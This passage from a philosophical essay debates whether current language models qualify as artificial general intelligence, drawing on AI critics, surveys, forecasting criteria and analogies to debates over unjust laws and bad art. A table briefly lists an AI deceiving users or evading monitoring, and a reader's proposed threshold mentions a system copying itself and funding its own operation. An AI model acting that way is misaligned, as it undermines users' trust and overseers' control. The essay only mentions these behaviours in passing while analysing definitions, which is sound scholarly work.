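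The complaint is fair against people who call such a standard "human-level", but weaker against someone who never meant to describe a typical person. Gubrud cared about machines that could replace people throughout industry and the army. An army includes surgeons, mechanics and cooks, so a machine that could replace all of them would need a wider range of skills than any one of them has.

### The ENIAC and the first general systems

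Most of the dispute is about premise 3, that present systems are general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defended it by comparing these systems to the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow, unreliable and hard to use. But its operators could program it with sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which was impossible on earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer. People now recognize the ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although every later computer is better. They predicted that in a few decades people will recognize the language models of 2023 as the first AGIs in the same way, despite their invented citations, biases and mistakes in arithmetic.

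According to the essay, language models differ from narrow systems in five ways: they cover almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, can work with images and sound as well as text, use dozens of languages, and take instruction. Taking instruction matters most to the argument. A user can describe a task the model was never trained for, perhaps with a few examples, and the model will attempt it. It can therefore attempt any task a person can describe, including ones its designers never thought of.

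The ENIAC was general but bad. Computer scientists can show that a machine is general without asking how well it performs, though, because they have an exact notion of generality. Alan Turing had described a universal machine, which can do whatever any other machine of his type can do if given a description of that machine. Its speed doesn't affect whether it is universal. Commenting on the *Nature* article in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same notion to intelligence. Easwaran suggests that intelligent behaviour has to suit the circumstances, which probably includes being quick enough. A universal machine imitating a clever one very slowly might be much less intelligent than the original. If so, generality is harder to separate from quality in minds than in computers.

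Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within about a week with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), which called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They argued that the models did not meet what they called the classical criteria for AGI, which Marcus had written up the previous year in consultation with Goertzel and Legg. The models fell short above all in reliability. They could not count, multiply five-digit numbers or consistently follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained all three. Marcus and Davis also asked Legg whether he accepted the essay's argument, and they took his reply to mean that the essay had lowered the standard for AGI.

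Some of this is now out of date. By September 2026 Astra was scoring 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The charge of moving the goalposts does not depend on arithmetic, but it is hard to prove. Although Legg and Goertzel were well placed to say what they had meant, nobody had fixed the classical criteria before Marcus wrote them down in 2022.

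Marcus and Davis made a better argument with two counterexamples. Physicists developed the World Wide Web to share scientific papers, and people now use it for shopping. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people now use them to train AI. Both have many uses that nobody planned, but neither is an AGI, so unplanned usefulness is not enough for general intelligence. This doesn't quite refute Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim, because a language model carries out a task when someone describes it, whereas the Web itself does not.

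The essay also never defines general intelligence. It says that the models have a significant level of it "according to the everyday meanings of those two words". A few months later, Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that AI researchers were hotly debating whether the term means anything coherent. If she is right, an appeal to everyday meanings will persuade only readers who already use the words in the same way. The essay does contain one fairly exact claim, that models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, pose and answer in language, and measure. Marcus and Davis attacked this claim directly, with examples such as cross-examining a hostile witness and reading a whole book, but they could do much less against the appeal to everyday meanings.

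The contrast with narrow AI is less clear than premise 3 implies. The reader who proposed the rule about every task also argued, under *AGI is Here*, that a narrow system is one that can do some things as well as a human but not others, and that an AGI therefore "can't have exceptions". By this definition, a model that writes excellent legal briefs but cannot plan a week is narrow. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system narrow if its makers fixed its tasks in advance, which would make the same model general with gaps. Their definition is closer to how Goertzel and Pennachin used the term for programs like Deep Blue, and the reader's stricter one would make every human narrow.

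Still, a machine's gaps may differ from a person's in ways that make the two hard to compare. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and to defy familiar patterns. A machine's success in many domains is therefore weaker evidence than a person's would be of ability in untested ones.

### The commentary in *Nature*

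In their *Nature* commentary, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from what they call a common informal definition, under which a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. The four, who between them work on machine learning, linguistics and philosophy, accept that general intelligence has no sharp boundary and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it even though they calculate better than any person.

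The commentary, as Johnson describes it, sorts the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second tier, the expert level, requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human has made. The four authors hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a possible top-tier discovery, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous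 question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as reported by AGI Society, an internal model generated the proposed proof and Astra then formalized and verified it.

They then respond to the familiar objections. In nearly every case they accept that the models have the fault or limitation but deny that it disqualifies them from having general intelligence, so they treat the objection as a criticism of the system rather than of the claim. Philosophers who discussed the commentary at Daily Nous, including Will Conner, Elisa Freschi and Ali Hasan, found several of the replies too quick.

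| Objection to calling the models AGI | Reply in the commentary | Answer to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too, and assert them confidently | Freschi: the models' mistakes are completely different from the ones people make |
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence | Conner: what matters about a body is that it lets a creature respond to feedback from its surroundings, and Hawking had one |
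| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered only when asked could still be intelligent | Conner: forming new goals in new situations may be part of *general* intelligence, and the oracle does not show otherwise |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year | Freschi: so large a difference suggests that children recognize patterns and models do not |
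| They have no model of the world | To have one is only to be able to predict what would happen if things were different | Hasan: this ignores John Searle's argument that a system could follow rules for handling symbols and understand nothing |

The reply about invented facts is fairly convincing, since people misremember and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The chess reply is weaker than it looks. The slow learner plays equally good chess, so his slow learning doesn't count against his skill, but the 2007 description of AGI included learning to solve new kinds of problem, and someone who needs ten years to learn each new game is worse at that. By the test of the car without an engine, slow learning may be a flaw in what makes a system general.

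Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that the commentary's standard shifts. The commentary first measures general intelligence against what humans can do, then calls critics' demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias", although its own definition is also anthropocentric. Controlling one's limbs is arguably a cognitive ability, and the alien on the radio lacks it. Story says the alien might be intelligent and still not have general intelligence as the commentary defines it.

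The four authors could repair this by restricting the definition to tasks that need no body. Many people already do, as Mitchell explained in Science Friday's *What Is AGI?*. She remarked there that ChatGPT is not going to fix anyone's plumbing. But the authors would then have to say why practical reasoning counts and physical tasks do not. The phrase "almost all" also leaves the reader to decide how many exceptions are too many. Relying on clear cases creates this problem because language models resemble people in some respects and calculators in others.

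The commentary also sets aside the view that even people lack general intelligence, because that view is too remote from most discussion of AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds something close to this view. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he calls the concept meaningless, except for the *g* factor, which he compares to horsepower, a real measurement that does not explain how a car moves. If Pinker is right, premise 3's contrast between narrow systems and general intelligence has no clear meaning. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blogger's reply to the commentary, takes the milder view that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

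### Maudlin's look-up table

Some critics accept that the models can do all these tasks but deny that doing them is intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, revives the old example of a table that lists every possible typed conversation up to some length, with a sensible next reply beside each. A machine that looks up its replies in the table could handle any task conducted entirely by text, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin would attribute intelligence only to the people who filled in the table.

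No one could build such a table. With 30 characters to choose from, there are 30<sup>1,000</sup> possible texts of a thousand characters, or about 10<sup>1,477</sup>, while the visible universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it does not matter, because the example shows that the right behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, so one cannot define intelligence as the ability to do certain tasks. How large an unintelligent system must be to produce the behaviour is a separate question, and he thinks that language models are unintelligent systems of a practical size.

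Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already prepared an answer to objections of this type. They call a criticism prescriptive if it demands that a system pass a test and also be built the right way. They reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, someone should improve the test. This reply works well against a critic who says that real intelligence must use logical symbols, but not against Maudlin, because the table already contains the right reply to every question on the improved test.

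A better defence of the commentary is that it offers behaviour as evidence. It argues that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates, and that we judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Maudlin replies that the evidence has to include everything we know. A shopper can recognize fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that many people have been making imitation fruit and that some of it may be on the shelf. When a person answers well, we also know that she has a human brain and grew up among other people, and we know that neither is true of the chatbot. Maudlin says it isn't bias to take this into account.

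He is right about evidence in general, but it is less clear which way this evidence points. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers built the models to predict text and that this known mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose that they understand anything. But knowing what a system is trained to do does not tell us how it does it, and Bergen told Johnson that researchers do not understand why they succeeded. Vannacci's argument would also have the odd consequence that if neuroscientists one day explained everything a person says in terms of her neurons, we would no longer need to suppose that she was intelligent.

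Quattrociocchi and colleagues give more useful evidence. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but by different criteria. When the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently even if the material included a warning that it was uncertain. Unlike Maudlin's table, which would behave perfectly forever, these models behave differently from people in cases that can be tested. A critic can treat this as a reason to deny that the models are general intelligences, or accept that they are and call it a serious fault.

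In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Edward Feser (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He thinks the commentary's definition is circular because it explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, which are presumably the tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to show that he has found gold and not pyrite. Similarly, Feser says, if a mere simulation of intelligence could meet a definition, meeting it does not show that a system is intelligent. For him, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another, and computers only imitate it. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could not produce real magic however good the show became.

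Feser's objection is strong against the commentary's title, which asks whether AI already has human-level intelligence, but weaker against premise 3. Researchers who called Deep Blue a narrow AI did not mean that it grasped abstract concepts, and Goertzel rejected the name "strong AI" partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about real minds. Someone can say that language models are general in the same sense that Deep Blue was narrow, and leave open whether any of them thinks. But "AGI" then means less than most newspaper readers suppose, which is a problem for anyone who recommends using the term in public.

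### What calling them AGI would achieve

The conclusion that people should use the label and ask how good the systems are does not follow from the premises alone. Someone could accept that the models are general and still think that calling them general does more harm than good. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think it would do good. They suspect that some people deny AGI exists because they fear its economic effects, and so confuse what AGI is with what it ought to be. They would prefer people to ask directly who benefits, who is harmed, and how to share the gains fairly.

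Willison hoped for a similar benefit from the word "AI". Whenever he wrote about the technology, someone would object that it was not really intelligent, and he wanted to discuss its risks and limits instead. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he apologized for implying that others should use the term too and said that using it was a personal decision. He had also kept "AGI" in reserve so that people could say "ChatGPT isn't AGI" to anyone who confused it with the machines in films, a reply that is not available to someone who adopts the broad definition of AGI.

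The main worry about the label's prestige is that it misleads people. Willison himself quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who says that marketers and executives use "AI" because laypeople misunderstand it, so investors expect enormous profits and customers expect the product to solve their problems. *AI terminology*, a short blog post, likewise says that loose use of "AI" makes critical analysis harder and suits the marketers. "AGI" probably misleads people more. *Turing cycles* complains that the *Nature* commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind robots like C-3PO and Commander Data, even though the commentary distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence. Salvaggio fears that the public will take the label to mean that a machine knows things and is aware of knowing them, and will trust the machine accordingly.

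A definition of AGI can be so undemanding that meeting it should impress nobody. Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* takes the words literally, to mean an AI system that is generally useful, and considers AGI achieved. But readers do not see the definition every time they see the term, so an argument meant to expose flawed systems to criticism could instead give them the reputation of better ones.

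The February 2026 post *AGI is Here* calls current models AGI in the hope that alarm will make people act to reduce the danger from later ones. It proposes four criteria that its author might have given in 2018: the system can think, make plans, achieve goals, and meaningfully attempt most tasks that a human can. It claims that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released that month, clearly meet the first three and would meet the fourth with better equipment, though making a peanut butter sandwich might be expensive. The post calls them "minimum viable AGI", by analogy with the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release, because it considers them just general enough to deserve the name.

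One reader of *AGI is Here* thought that people who heard AGI had arrived would try the models, feel underwhelmed, and ignore the next warning. He would rather describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, because that progress is alarming whatever one calls it. Others said the post would only frighten people who were already frightened. Salvaggio expects the AGI label to make people trust the machines too much, while the first reader expects it to make them ignore warnings. Both may be right about different audiences, but neither offers evidence of how people react.

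A low bar for AGI can also admit systems that could never have caused the upheavals people feared from it. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary person would qualify, but ordinary people do not invent new technologies or design better AI. Many of the consequences people care about would come from systems between an ordinary person and a superintelligence, so having the separate term "superintelligence" does not solve the problem. Another reader of the post suggested several thresholds in that range, including a system that could copy itself to another computer and earn enough to pay for its own operation, one that could replace a junior office worker, and one that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Each of these is a better guide to what to expect than the label "AGI" or "not AGI".

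The broad definition is most useful in an argument with someone who has already announced that AGI is here. When Huang said so, Marcus denied it. A critic could instead grant the label for the sake of argument, point out that this AGI is hard to monitor, and ask what Huang proposes to do about it. She would not have to persuade anyone else to call it an AGI.

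## The same argument about unjust laws and bad art

Philosophers of law and art were arguing about broad definitions long before anyone proposed one for AGI. Defenders of broad definitions argued that if a wicked statute is not a law, nobody can condemn it as a bad law, and that if only good paintings are art, critics have no bad art to attack. Both debates went on long enough for opponents to find cases where this argument fails.

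### Hart on wicked statutes

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a broad concept of law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He was answering Gustav Radbruch, a German jurist who had once believed that an evil statute is still valid law. The Nazi dictatorship changed Radbruch's mind. He concluded that this belief had made German lawyers submissive, and that a statute that violates basic moral principles has no legal force, even if the legislature enacted it correctly.

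After the war, German courts heard cases against people who had used Nazi law against their personal enemies. In the case Hart discusses, a woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported him in 1944 for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave from the army. A court sentenced him to death, but he went back to the front instead. When prosecutors charged her in 1949 with unlawfully depriving him of his freedom, she argued that his punishment had been lawful under the statutes of the time. In Hart's account, the appeal court convicted her, ruling that the statute was void because it offended the conscience of all decent people.

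Hart had some sympathy with the wish to punish her, but objected to the court's reasoning. The court had to choose between letting her go free and punishing her for something that was legal when she did it, which most legal systems forbid on principle. The court made this hard choice look like an ordinary conviction by denying that the statute was ever law. Hart thought it would have been more honest to punish her under an openly retrospective statute.

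Hart later conceded, in the notes to *Laws and Morals*, chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that he had the facts wrong. The real court held that the Nazi statute did not violate natural law, and convicted the wife because she had no duty to inform and had done so for purely personal reasons. Hart's version should therefore count as hypothetical. This does his argument little harm, since he was asking what a court ought to say in such a case.

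Hart's main reason for the broad concept was that it lets critics speak plainly. Anyone can understand the criticism that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed". But if a critic says that the statute is not law at all, many people will not believe her, and she will have to win a philosophical argument before they listen to her moral one. Hart quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who remarked that if a condemned man objects that the law contradicts God's law, the court will show him that his argument fails by hanging him.

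The broad concept of law also keeps different questions separate. *Laws and Morals* distinguishes whether to obey an evil rule, whether to accept punishment for disobeying it or escape (as Socrates had to decide), and whether a later government should punish people for evil acts that the rule permitted. Someone can reasonably think the informer acted wickedly but the state should not punish her. A ruling that the statute was never law seems to settle all these questions at once.

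Much of this applies to AGI. Deciding whether a current model is an AGI doesn't settle whether to trust its medical advice, let it run unattended or make its makers pay for its mistakes, though denying that it is one may feel like an answer. Hart accused Radbruch of greatly overvaluing the fact that a rule is legally valid, as if it settled whether to obey. People on both sides of the AGI dispute overvalue the label in a similar way.

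Hart also thought that people who are used to thinking that laws can be wicked are more likely to remember that a valid law may not deserve obedience. He offered no evidence for this guess about psychology.

### Fuller's reply

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, made the opposite guess in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). German lawyers before Hitler had accepted the separation of law from morality more completely than lawyers anywhere else. He thought this prepared them to accept as law anything that was called law and "was printed at government expense". History gives his view some support, but it is hard to tell from one country whether a definition made the difference.

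Fuller's more important objection was that much of Nazi law was defective as law, as well as odious in its aims. Hart had written as if it differed from English law only in its aims. Fuller argued that law has an "internal morality", a set of formal principles. Waldron (2008), in *Positivism and Legality*, gives the examples that laws should be clear, general and prospective. In 1934, after a purge in which more than seventy Nazis died, Hitler had his cabinet pass a law that retroactively legalised the killings. There were also rumours of secret statutes, and judges ignored even published Nazi statutes when it suited them.

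The informer case shows the same thing. One of the two statutes the wife relied on imposed the death penalty for publicly undermining the nation's will to fight, but her husband had spoken to her privately at home. Nazi courts generally ignored the word "publicly". The other statute covered some private remarks but allowed only imprisonment. So Fuller can ask whether these statutes made the husband's remarks a capital crime before anyone asks whether they were too evil to be law.

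He concluded that the existence of a legal system is a matter of degree. A single retroactive statute may be a tolerable fault, and English and American lawyers would still call it law. But suppose a king leaves his country in anarchy and announces every six months that everything done so far was lawful. His fault is the same, but it is so extensive that he has not created even a defective legal system.

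In practice, Hart and Fuller were closer than they sounded. Fuller, like Hart and Radbruch, preferred a retrospective statute for the informers. He thought it would mark a sharp break with the past. Dyzenhaus (2008), in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, judges that Fuller described the case better, because Hart did not appreciate how ordinary questions of criminal law in such a case are bound up with what fidelity to law requires.

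Hart accepted in *Laws and Morals* that rules cannot guide people unless they are intelligible, possible to obey and mostly not retrospective. He added that meeting these conditions is "unfortunately compatible with very great iniquity". Waldron finds that Hart never gave Fuller a clear answer, and that he seems to say in some writings that law cannot exist without such principles and to deny it in others.

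Both men can be right about different faults. A government could write a clear statute that enslaves part of the population and announce it in advance, and its judges could apply it scrupulously. That statute would be monstrous, but it would not fail as law in the way a secret statute does. Fuller would reply that the two kinds of fault tend to occur together, because the Nazis broke the formal principles most in the areas of law where their aims were most evil, and much less in ordinary private law. Finding one fault is therefore a reason to look for the other, though they are still different faults.

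### Weitz on describing and praising

The dispute about art is partly over whether the word "art" describes or praises. Weitz (1956), in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics*, thought it could do either. When people use it to describe, they usually mean something a person made with skill and imagination in a public medium such as stone or words. No single feature is essential, though, since someone can sensibly call a piece of driftwood a lovely sculpture. When people use the word to praise, they apply it only to things that meet their favourite standard, so "this is art, but not good art" makes no sense. Weitz called definitions based on such a standard "honorific".

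Weitz also argued that nobody can state the necessary and sufficient conditions for being art, because art is an open concept. He was applying the idea of open texture to things that artists keep inventing. Critics had to decide whether *Finnegans Wake* was similar enough to earlier novels to extend the word "novel" to it, because they couldn't settle the question by checking the book against a list. People can close a concept for a special purpose, as with "surviving Greek tragedies", but he thought that closing "tragedy" or "art" itself would shut out the creativity that art depends on.

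This gives a broad definition of AGI less support than it may seem to. If a new case calls for a decision, people can decide either to admit it or to exclude it. Weitz's reason for keeping the concept of art open also applies less well to AGI. A strict definition of painting might discourage a painter who wants to exhibit, but engineers can build whatever machine they like without agreement on what to call it.

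Weitz's treatment of honorific definitions is more useful. The critics Clive Bell and Roger Fry defined art as "significant form", meaning certain combinations of line, colour and shape. Weitz thought this failed as a definition but was valuable as advice to look at those elements again, at a time when people cared mostly about what a picture represented. Similarly, someone who rejects "nothing is an AGI until it learns from experience" as a definition may still take it as advice to examine whether a system learns from experience.

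### Dickie on bad art

George Dickie tried to give a purely descriptive definition of art. Schroeder (2013) quotes his later version in *Art, Value, and Function*, which defines a work of art as "an artifact of a kind created to be presented to an artworld public". This covers Marcel Duchamp's urinal and does not require merit. Dickie insisted that a definition has to leave room for bad art, because people speak of "bad art" and "mediocre art" without contradicting themselves. *Evaluative and Classificatory Uses of the Expression "Work of Art"* gives the example of William McGonagall, whose work nobody doubts is poetry, although it is terrible and he had no sense of rhythm or rhyme and no feeling for words.

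Schroeder answers that if a definition of art requires only modest merit, a work can meet it and still be bad compared with other art, just as a small elephant is still a big animal. The same goes for AGI, so wanting to criticize bad AGIs is not by itself a reason to define AGI as loosely as possible.

Schroeder has a more serious objection to the idea that presenting an object to the right audience makes it art. Artists want their work to be called art because art has prestige, which past artists earned with exceptional skill. Dickie's theory lets an artist claim that label without the skill, but this is worth doing only while most people still associate art with skill. If everyone came to accept that calling something art is enough to make it art, he expects the prestige would fade and the label would become pointless to claim.

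The same objection applies to announcements of AGI. A company gains from announcing AGI under a definition that is easy to meet only while most people still associate the term with stricter ones, such as Gubrud's.

### When a flaw disqualifies

Some flaws are harder to separate from membership in a category than injustice in a law or bad rhymes in a poem. The philosopher Mark Rowe argued that a broken tin opener is not, strictly, a tin opener, because a tin opener must be able to open tins. *Evaluative and Classificatory Uses* replies with the example of a man who buys a tin opener, breaks it and repairs it. He has surely owned one tin opener throughout. It is a tin opener because of its proper function, which is what it would do if it were working. A heart with blocked arteries is still a heart for the same reason.

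"AGI" is closer to "swimmer" than to "tin opener", because "swimmer" classifies people by what they can do. A bad swimmer may be slow or clumsy, but a person who sinks every time is not a swimmer. If "AGI" worked like "tin opener", a machine built to be generally intelligent might still count as an AGI after it had lost every ability, which hardly anyone would accept.

A flaw is independent of membership in a class if a member could have the flaw to any degree, with everything else unchanged, and still be a member. Rudeness is independent of being a swimmer, because even the rudest swimmer is still a swimmer, but a tendency to sink is not. On Hart's view, injustice is independent of being a law, whereas on Fuller's view, secrecy is not independent of it. The argument for a broad definition works without qualification when the flaw is independent. When it is not, a little of the flaw makes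 something a bad member and a lot of it makes it a non-member, so someone has to decide where the limit is.

Common complaints about AI systems can be sorted by this test.

| Complaint | Independent of general intelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It treats some groups of people unfairly | Yes | A thorough bigot can still be generally intelligent |
| It costs too much | Yes | The price does not change what the system can do |
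| People use it for fraud | Yes | The harm comes from the use, and a more able system may do more of it |
| It deceives its users or evades monitoring | Yes | Doing this well takes ability |
| It is unreliable | No | A system that fails at nearly everything has no general ability |
| It cannot learn anything new | Probably not | The 2007 description of AGI includes learning to solve new problems |
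| It fails at unfamiliar kinds of task | No | Coping with a variety of tasks is what makes it general |
| It does not really understand | Depends on the definition | Feser makes understanding part of intelligence, while the *Nature* commentary relies on behaviour |

Unreliability is the most important of the doubtful cases. Hart notes that a single law can exist even if people obey it in only a minority of cases, but a whole legal system cannot. Similarly, a model can fail at one kind of task most of the time and still be general, but it cannot fail at most kinds. Small errors can also add up. Suppose a job has twenty steps, errors at different steps are unrelated, and the system never corrects its mistakes. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will finish only about 36 per cent of jobs correctly (0.95<sup>20</sup>). At 99 per cent per step, it will finish about 82 per cent.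 A fault that looks minor in short answers can therefore make a system fail at most long tasks.

Failure to learn is a less clear case, because a person who can no longer form lasting memories may still reason well, and few people would say he has lost his general intelligence. He can still follow a new explanation as he hears it. Similarly, a language model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, even if it retains nothing afterwards. A system that could not do even this would be more limited than he is, and much closer to Deep Blue.

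Two of the complaints in the table can also turn into different ones. A model that underrates job applications from women is unfair to them, and it also misjudges who would do the job well. If such mistakes spread to most of its work, the complaint becomes one about reliability. A complaint about high cost may likewise become one about intelligence. Bach counted a system's need for vast computing power against the claim that it is intelligent, and Wang defined intelligence partly as coping with too few resources.

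The test's result therefore depends on the definition of AGI. Someone who, like Agüera y Arcas, asks for breadth at almost any level of skill can tolerate a lot of unreliability before withdrawing the label, while for Wang a system that cannot adapt is not intelligent at all. Each has to say what makes a system an AGI before he can use the test. But they can agree about fraud and unfair treatment without agreeing on a definition, because those faults don't disqualify a system under either one.

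## The argument for operational criteria, and what happens without them

Whether a claim of AGI is true does depend on the definition, and those who want operational criteria think that too many decisions now depend on such claims. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A claim is worth making only if it could turn out to be false.
2. Unless people say which test decides whether something is an AGI, they use the word for different things and may not notice.
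3. Predictions, bets and contracts about AGI need a rule for settling them, which both sides accept beforehand.
4. A vague claim favours whoever profits from it, because that person can decide later what it meant.
5. So anyone who announces or predicts AGI should first name the test.

The idea that a good claim must be refutable comes mainly from Popper, though he used falsifiability to separate scientific theories from other statements and did not think the others worthless. He also pointed out that no observation can refute a bare claim that something exists, because there is always somewhere else to look. "AGI will arrive one day" has a similar weakness, because however exactly AGI is defined, it could still arrive later. "AGI will arrive by the end of 2027" can be refuted, so a prediction needs a deadline as well as a definition.

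People can also reject clearly false claims without a test, for example that a pocket calculator is an AGI. Operational criteria are useful in doubtful cases, which are the ones people argue about.

### Turing's game and the tests that followed

Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words, he wrote, finding it would take something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions, and the interrogator tries to work out which is the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

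Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. Unlike the claim that "machines will think one day", this prediction could turn out to be wrong. Turing considered the original question, whether machines can think, too meaningless to discuss, so he would hardly have minded if Strawson had accused him of changing the subject. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

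In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, described four possible operational definitions in what seemed to him increasing order of difficulty.

| Test | What the machine has to do | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game, in the version for the $100,000 Loebner Prize | Convince half the judges that it is human in a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures | The exact rules, which the organizers meant to fix only after a program had won a smaller prize |
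| Coffee test | Go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee | How many houses, and how often it may fail |
| Robot college student | Enrol at a university, take classes as people do and get a degree | Which university, and which degree |
| Employment test | Have at least the potential to automate economically important jobs | Which jobs are important, and how well the machine must do them |

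Muehlhauser leaned towards Nilsson's employment test. To complete it, he suggested a standard list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. He admitted the test was a little unfair, because probably no one person could pass every exam. But he thought that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI would learn much faster.

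His own discussion contains a problem for this test. He imagined a "Kludge AI", made by joining many narrow programs together, and denied that it would have general intelligence because it might not cope with arbitrary new problems or apply what it learned in one field to another. Yet if the list of examinations is public, engineers could write a narrow program for each one and combine them into a Kludge AI that would pass the employment test.

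Nilsson had also changed his test. He first required programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and later required only that we be able to automate those jobs, partly because many of them will disappear, as making buggy whips did. The change is sensible, but it is harder to check whether a machine could do a job than whether it does.

Muehlhauser thought people could start work without first choosing a test. People had done useful things with the concepts of "number" and "self-driving car" without precise definitions. He used the employment test as a working definition and expected to replace it within twenty years.

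### The survey of AI researchers

If people use one word for different things, their predictions should depend on which definition they have in mind. The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published at six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 15 per cent took part, and randomly assigned them different versions of a question.

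The organizers asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The organizers asked 774 participants about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This forecast reached 10 per cent in 2037 and 50 per cent only in 2116. In both cases, the organizers told participants to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

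An occupation is presumably a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task, they could do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But it was 69 years later, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know why participants gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Participants may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have predicted adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. People who have just thought about surgeons may well give later dates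 than people who have been thinking about "tasks".

The result supports operational definitions less than it first appears to. The participants already had fairly exact definitions, so stating a definition evidently does not ensure that people answer the question as written. But if the organizers had asked only when AGI would arrive, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency, and a single average would have combined the two ways of thinking.

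Even professional readers can overlook a question's wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment, which the question had expressly excluded. Definitions of the same term also vary between surveys. In a questionnaire that researchers answered in 2012 and 2013 for Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), "high-level machine intelligence" meant a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2023 survey's definition used "every" instead of "most", so the two surveys' dates are not directly comparable.

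The 2047 estimate is also inexact. Some participants gave the probability of success by a fixed year, and others gave the year in which success would reach a fixed probability. For the question about tasks, an even chance of success was 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

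A shared definition would not end the disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions account for much of the apparent dispute, but that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

### Settling a forecast or a bet

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people predict the answer to a question and administrators later settle it by rules that everyone could read beforehand. Matthew Barnett wrote one such question about the first general AI system. A single unified system had to meet four conditions:

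- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can exchange text, images and audio with it.
- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, if it has suitable robotic equipment.
- It averages at least 90 per cent on a large set of questions across many subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each.
- It solves at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

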